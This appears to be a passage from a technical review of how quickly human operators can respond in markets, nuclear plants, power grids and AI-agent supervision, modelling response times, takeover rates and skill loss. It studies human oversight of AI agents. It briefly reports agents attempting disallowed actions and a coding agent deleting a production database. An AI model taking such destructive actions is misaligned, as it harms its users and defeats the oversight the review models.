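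Later work questions whether fast programs are the cause. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,529 such jumps from 2007 and 2008. In about 60 per cent, a single order had moved the price by at least 0.5 per cent, and a person could have placed that order. However, the data recorded times only to the second. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) used finer data on 100 heavily traded stocks and found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before a jump, and the largest price changes occurred with small trading volumes. The paper concludes that the main cause is a brief shortage of open orders, regardless of who withdraws them.

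The dispute over who starts the jumps does not affect how quickly people can stop them. When Henrichs and colleagues allowed jumps to last two seconds instead of 1.5, their counts rose by less than 12 per cent, so most jumps end almost at once. In Braun and colleagues' data, the price had nearly recovered after one more trade in about a quarter of jumps, and a halt of several minutes would only have delayed that recovery. But in about 30 per cent of jumps, the price regained less than a fifth of the change even after many trades.

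### Automatic action first, people later

Designers of nuclear plants assume operators will respond slowly. Under the 30-minute rule common in Europe, a plant's automatic systems must be able to keep it safe for the first half hour of an accident without operator action. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor extends this period to 72 hours, with systems that rely on gravity and natural circulation instead of powered pumps.

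To test such a design, an analyst simulates the accident, assuming operators do nothing helpful before the period ends, and checks that the plant stays within its safety limits. Even half an hour may be too short, since about two fifths of crews would need longer in a case like the complex Halden scenario.

The rule does not prevent operators from acting early and doing harm, as they did at Three Mile Island. A simulation that leaves operators out for 30 minutes also leaves out such mistakes, so a full risk analysis has to add them separately.

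Power grids have remedial action schemes, which detect a known problem and automatically carry out a prepared response. Rangarajan and Roald (2023), in *Optimal Design and Cascading Failure Evaluation of Remedial Action Schemes*, designed one for a test grid with 24 nodes and 2,850 megawatts of demand. If a certain line exceeds its rating, the scheme disconnects a 155-megawatt generator and other plants replace the lost power. They compared three ways of running the grid and simulated the same nine line failures for each.

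| Way of running the grid | Generation cost | Load lost in all nine cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest schedule, no precautions | $61,001 | 7,833 MW |
| Remedial scheme and adapted schedule | $62,784 | 0 |
| Schedule that prevents overloads after any single line failure | $68,197 | 0 |

Without precautions, the grid lost an average of 870 megawatts per failure, or 31 per cent of demand. The scheme and the adapted schedule together reduced this to zero. Three of the nine failures do not overload the line the scheme monitors, so the adapted schedule must have protected the grid in those cases. The fairest comparison is with the cautious schedule in the last row, which gives the same protection but costs about 9 per cent more.

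The scheme is also much less reliable when demand differs from the pattern it was designed for. Rangarajan and Roald randomly varied the load at each node by up to about 50 per cent while keeping the total constant. They found a workable schedule in 55 of 100 cases. When one important line failed, a cascade followed in 27 of those 55. The scheme's action was too weak in 16 of the 27, and in the other 11 the overloads were on lines it did not monitor. If an automatic action in the nine-minute example worked only half the time, operators would be late in 33 per cent of cases instead of 9 per cent.

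Rangarajan and Roald's simulator does not track the time between failures, so it cannot show how many minutes a partly successful scheme would give operators.

Slower protection relays would also give operators time, but they would expose equipment to more damage. At a constant current, a short circuit that lasts one second produces ten times as much heat as one that lasts a tenth of a second. Even a moderate overload can put a line out of service for hours, as in the model by Anghel and colleagues. A simulation that delays the relays but leaves out this damage will make slow protection look better than it is.

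### When to take control back from an AI agent

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a project, such as a piece of software, that can be in one of two modes. In the first, an AI agent works alone. In the second, a person directs the work with the AI's help and decides how much effort to spend on checking.

The agent causes two kinds of incident. In a state incident, it has a false picture of the project, and in an action incident, it attempts something impossible or not allowed. The model is a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further ones. In the simulations, the rate of incidents of type *i* is

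λᵢ(*t*) = μᵢ + (1 − *e*) Σ φᵢⱼ(*t* − *s*),

where μᵢ is a constant background rate and *e* is the checking effort, from 0 to 1. The sum runs over all past incidents, each of type *j* at time *s*, and φᵢⱼ gives the extra risk that remains after the time since then.

Checking can be very effective when incidents readily trigger others. Suppose each incident directly causes an average of 0.9 more. A single background incident then leads to an average cluster of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 incidents, including itself. A checking effort of 0.5 halves the triggering to 0.45, which shrinks the average cluster to about 1.8.

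The supervisor tries to maximise the project's progress and final quality minus several costs. Human work and checking cost more than letting the AI work alone, and every handover adds a cost. There are also penalties for an unstable project and for setting a high switching rate.

The supervisor controls that rate rather than the exact moment of a handover. At a rate ν, the wait follows the exponential distribution discussed earlier, with an average of 1/ν, so very quick takeovers are too common. With an average wait of 12 minutes, 34 per cent of takeovers happen within five minutes, compared with 12 per cent for a lognormal response with the same mean and a σ of 0.6.

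Yan and colleagues trained a program to choose the switching rates, the checking effort and the person's actions. In an example run, the program raised the takeover rate after incidents and became more likely to return control to the AI after a quiet period. It scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. The best balance between AI and human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge for 0.9 per cent of the time if incidents triggered others at half the standard strength, 46 per cent at the standard strength and 74 per cent at 1.5 times that strength. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75 to 125 per cent of its standard value cut the person's share from 76 to 14 per cent.

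There is some evidence that incidents cluster. In records of AI coding sessions, a model that used past incidents predicted new ones better than a model that didn't. But the test covered only 52 incidents, and a difficult task could produce several errors in a row even if none caused the next. The effects of checking and the costs in the simulations are assumed, not measured.

The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident immediately. Yan and colleagues note that if detection takes time, incidents can accumulate before the takeover, which may make continuous supervision more valuable. They also exclude emergencies that need an immediate override, such as the coding agent's deletion of a company's production database in nine seconds, because handovers in the model happen at random times. With an average wait of 12 minutes, only about 1 per cent of takeovers would come within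 nine seconds, even if someone noticed the deletion the moment it began.

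## Simulating AI support that speeds up operators' diagnosis

AI support tools are meant to shorten operators' response time, whereas pauses and speed limits give operators more time to respond. The tools may detect a fault early, identify its likely cause or propose a remedy, but the operator still makes the decision. A modeller can describe such a tool by the minutes it saves, the minutes operators spend checking its advice, how often the advice is wrong, and how often operators accept wrong advice.

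### Time saved and time lost

Suppose detection takes 1 minute, diagnosis 8, communication 3 and execution 3, for a total of 15 minutes. A tool that halves diagnosis time reduces the total to 11 minutes, not 7.5, because the other stages take as long as before. Even with instant diagnosis, the total would be 7 minutes.

If the tool gives wrong advice in 5 per cent of cases, adding 20 minutes to each, the mean response time rises from 11 to 12 minutes. That is still faster than without the tool, but one case in 20 takes 31 minutes, about twice as long as it would without the tool.

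The next table shows the chance of a late response under each of several deadlines. The assumed response times are lognormal, with medians of 15 minutes without the tool, 11 with right advice and 31 with wrong advice.

| Time available (minutes) | No tool, σ = 0.28 | Tool, σ = 0.28 | No tool, σ = 0.6 | Tool, σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 65% | 75% | 58% |
| 15 | 50% | 18% | 50% | 33% |
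| 20 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 19% |
| 30 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 12% | 7% |

If operators' response times vary little (σ = 0.28), the tool helps them meet short deadlines but makes them four times as likely to miss a 30-minute one. If their times already vary widely, slow responses are common without the tool, and the tool helps at every deadline shown.

Operators can catch some wrong advice by checking it. Let *T*₀ be the response time without the tool, *s* the minutes saved, *c* the checking time, *q* the chance of wrong advice, *a* the chance that operators accept it and *w* the minutes lost if they do. If they always accept right advice, and diagnose the fault themselves after rejecting wrong advice, the mean response time is

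E(*T*) = *T*₀ − *s* + *c* + *q*[*aw* + (1 − *a*)*s*].

If a two-minute check catches 80 per cent of the wrong advice, the mean response time rises from 12 to 13.4 minutes. But with fixed stage times, the check cuts the share of late responses from 5 to 1 per cent when the deadline is 30 minutes, and makes every response late when it is 12 minutes. Operators who distrust the tool so much that they reject even correct advice need 17 minutes, two more than they would without the tool.

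The formula also treats each piece of advice as independent. A tool that gives a wrong diagnosis after one failure may well give another after the next, so a simulation should not draw the tool's errors independently within a cascade.

Some evidence on checking time comes from other fields. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI support for analysing sleep recordings. Users needed notably more time when the AI showed its reasoning, though the difference may shrink with practice. One user came to examine only the events the AI had flagged, which saves time but leaves anything the AI misses unnoticed.

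An AI's explanations do not always slow people down. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, 30 people diagnosed spacecraft faults with help from an AI of high, medium or low accuracy. Their performance, measured partly by time to diagnosis, was better when the AI explained its recommendations.

Checking time may also depend on the stakes. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a review for Idaho National Laboratory, cites evidence that higher risk can make people more accurate but slower to verify automated advice. If grid operators react the same way, checks will take longest late in a cascade, when operators have the least time.

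### Experiments with operators

None of the 2025 and 2026 grid and nuclear studies described below timed operators both with and without AI support. The closest recent comparison is a study by Amazu and colleagues that used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Two groups of 21 participants had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. One group also had an AI system that detected the fault early, warned of its consequences and showed a shortened procedure for the situation.

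In two scenarios without an alarm flood, the group with AI switched to manual control and restored the pressure significantly faster. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The researchers made about 30 comparisons between the two groups, so this one difference could easily be due to chance. With 21 people per group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Even so, a modeller should not assume that time saved in a scenario without an alarm flood carries over to a cascade.

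*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 47 participants, with and without AI support, in a similar simulation. The support improved performance and reduced workload. The researchers report better situation awareness in their abstract, but warn elsewhere that awareness may fall and operators may rely too much on the system. The two papers share several authors and may share participants, so they may not be independent evidence.

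Abbas and colleagues summarise a 2012 nuclear power study in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events. The system cut both decision time and errors by 25 per cent. A modeller could apply the same cut to the eight-minute diagnosis, which would reduce the 15-minute response to 13 minutes.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tests GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a power grid control room. Operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT use it to prevent lines from overloading over the next 24 hours. It offers several plans with evidence for and against each, which should discourage operators from just accepting a single recommendation.

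All eight senior operators who used the tool took part in a guided exercise with 11 tasks. Four needed no help, two asked a question near the end and two needed help more often. Three operators, two of them selected for their good results, then used the tool freely and rated their workload as minimal. The study provides no value for *s*, *q* or *a*, because it did not measure time saved and the AI never gave poor advice during the test. Planning a day ahead is also very different from responding within minutes.

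The study belongs to AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report covering work up to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios but no results from operators. AI4REALNET (2026) presents a platform that connects an operator's screen and AI agents to Grid2Op, a grid simulator that the French grid operator RTE originally developed. Researchers could use the platform to time operators' responses to the same overload with and without AI advice.

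Other recent work tests only software or has yet to report results:

- *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) covers 480 runs of an AI agent on grid studies, using two AI vendors, six prompts and four grid sizes, from 100 to 100,000 nodes. The researchers recorded the computer's processing time, not an operator's response time.
- Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, expect an AI assistant to shorten grid studies significantly.
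- *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (2025) describes two software experiments. In one, an agent dealt with an abnormal boron concentration, and in the other it wrote a new procedure based on an existing manual.
- Yamani and colleagues had begun experiments on whether colour-coding an AI's confidence affects operators' behaviour and trust.

*Extended Testing Strategies for Enhancing Reliability of an Intelligent Decision Support System* (Jang and Koo, 2026) sets out software tests for a prototype at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. The prototype blocks its own advice and sounds an alarm when its confidence falls too low. In a simulation, operators would then take as long to respond as they do without the system, and they would have one more alarm to handle. The tests have to rely on simulator data because the use of real plant data is restricted,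 so the measured error rate may be too low for accidents that the simulator reproduces poorly.

### NuHF-Claw

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, combine an AI assistant with a simulated operator. While the real operator works, the program predicts how demanding the next steps will be and uses the prediction to limit what the AI may do. It has five parts:

1. A neural network identifies the fault from the plant's readings.
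2. Another program finds the relevant procedure and works out which screens and buttons each step requires.
3. A model based on ACT-R, the general model of human cognition mentioned earlier, simulates how the operator searches the screen, remembers information and clicks. This gives a workload estimate and a median time. The program adds a lognormal spread with NRC's default σ of 0.28 to calculate the chance of running out of time.
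4. A language model assesses the working conditions and estimates the chance of a mistake for other reasons.
5. A Bayesian network combines these estimates into a risk for the proposed action. If the risk is low, the AI may help the operator move between screens. If it is high, the AI can only suggest an action and explain the risk, and the operator must approve it.

The researchers tested the framework with shutdown procedures on a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor. They first mention three graduate students but later six participants. Six is more plausible because the set-up matches the InSight-R experiment described earlier, in which six students worked through known procedures.

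For one emergency, the program predicted a workload of 56 out of 100 for the busiest operator and 33 and 37 for two others. It also identified a sequence of 11 consecutive screen interactions as a likely source of errors. Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted times closely matched the students' recorded actions and that questionnaires confirmed the workload estimates.

These results are about predicting workload and time. The researchers did not compare operators with and without the AI's advice or test whether the limits stopped wrong advice.

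The framework could be slow in an emergency, since the language model needs up to 150 seconds for its assessment. Waiting that long for advice would lengthen the 11-minute response in the example to 13.5 minutes and eliminate most of the saving. The strictest limits also apply when the operator is overloaded, so operators have the most to approve when they are short of time. The risk estimate may also be too low, because NRC's default σ is much smaller than the spread EPRI measured in responses to alarms.

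### Loss of skill through reliance

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. People who approve an agent's work get less practice at doing it themselves. The agent also produces more than they can read, so approval becomes routine. When the agent fails, they lack the skill and the up-to-date understanding of the situation they need to take over. Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

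The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, tired users who approve too readily will reward output that is easy to approve, which makes careless approval even more likely.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives its user results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to follow and authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that users often don't study explanations closely, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust.

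This position paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from programming, writing and medicine. It also combines two effects that a simulation should separate. An operator whose attention drifts during a shift will detect a fault later, even with no loss of skill, whereas one who has lost skill over months may notice the fault at once but take longer to diagnose it without the tool.

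A simple model of the second effect is

*D*(*t*) = *D*₁ − (*D*₁ − *D*₀) e^(−ρ*t*/τ),

where *D* is the diagnosis time without the tool, *D*₀ its value with full skill and *D*₁ the longest it can become. The time since the last unaided practice is *t*, the share of diagnoses for which the operator relies on the tool is ρ, and τ sets how quickly skill fades. The table uses illustrative values of 8 minutes for *D*₀, 16 minutes for *D*₁ and 12 months for τ, with an operator who always relies on the tool.

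| Months without unaided practice | Unaided diagnosis (minutes) | Total unaided response (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 16.8 |
| 6 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| 12 | 13.1 | 20.1 |
| 24 | 14.9 | 21.9 |

An operator who relies on the tool only half the time loses skill half as fast. In both cases the response still takes 11 minutes when the tool works, so everyday records show no decline. If the tool is unavailable in 10 per cent of emergencies, the mean response after a year without practice is 11.9 minutes, still well below the original 15. But an operator who could always meet an 18-minute deadline before the tool was introduced now misses it whenever the tool is unavailable.

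The Idaho experiments described earlier give a rough idea of how large the loss could be. Students took 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as professionals on simple control-room tasks. If an operator's skill fell to the students' level, an eight-minute diagnosis would take about 14 to 19 minutes. This estimate is probably pessimistic, since people who once had a skill may keep part of it. The experiments also compared two separate groups, so they did not measure how quickly skill fades.

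Operators' loss of unaided skill might appear only under pressure. In the Louisiana pipeline experiments, professionals outperformed students only at the higher alarm rate. An organisation that tested its operators' unaided skill in a scenario with few alarms could therefore miss a decline.

The argument is also weaker for control rooms than for programming because operators practise differently. Programmers practise by doing their daily work, so an agent that takes over the work also takes away the practice. Serious accidents are so rare that nuclear operators have to practise for them mainly on simulators. If that training continues without the tool, they may lose little skill. A direct test would time operators' unaided diagnosis before the tool is introduced and again some months later, with only some of them practising without it in between. None of the experiments described above did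 this.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, among other remedies. They also suggest planting known errors in the AI's output to see whether users notice. A modeller could use the results to estimate *a*. If operators accept 4 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 44 per cent.

Another suggestion is that users record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the example, a full diagnosis would then still take the usual eight minutes, so the tool would save no time. Lee (2026), in *Human System Interface Design Considerations for Adding an Operator Support System*, advises against this order when a quick diagnosis is critical. In the sleep study, sessions also took about twice as long when users received AI support for a later quality check instead of from the start. Recording one's own judgement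 first therefore suits training and day-ahead planning better than an emergency.

### Fast cascades and faster automation

No support tool can make operators fast enough to stop a fast cascade. The fast cascade that Henneaux and colleagues simulated lasted 3.9 seconds, while the operator in the example needs seven minutes even with an instant, correct diagnosis. The tool can help only earlier, by letting operators stop the slow cascade before the grid becomes unstable. In a simulation, it should therefore make fast cascades rarer without changing the damage each one does.

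Engineers could also use the same technology in automatic controllers, which act without waiting for a person. An overloaded power line heats at the same rate however fast the software is, so a quicker automatic correction can give operators more time. But speed can also do harm, as in the COSMIC test described earlier, where without a half-second delay two relays would both have disconnected customers when one was enough.

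In markets and software, machines can also determine how long operators have to respond. Suppose operators have 15 minutes and their median response time is also 15 minutes, so they are late half the time. An AI tool cuts the median to 11 minutes, but faster programs cut the time available to 11 minutes too. With a σ of 0.6 and wrong advice in 5 per cent of cases, operators are now late 52 per cent of the time. If the time available instead halves to 7.5 minutes, they are late 75 per cent of the time, despite their faster diagnosis.

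Faster agents also give their supervisors more to check. If an agent proposes 10 actions an hour and each check takes three minutes, checking fills half the supervisor's time. At 30 actions an hour, checking would take 90 minutes of work every hour, and a backlog would build up as in an alarm flood. A support tool that cut each check to two minutes would stop the backlog from growing, but the supervisor would have no time for anything else.
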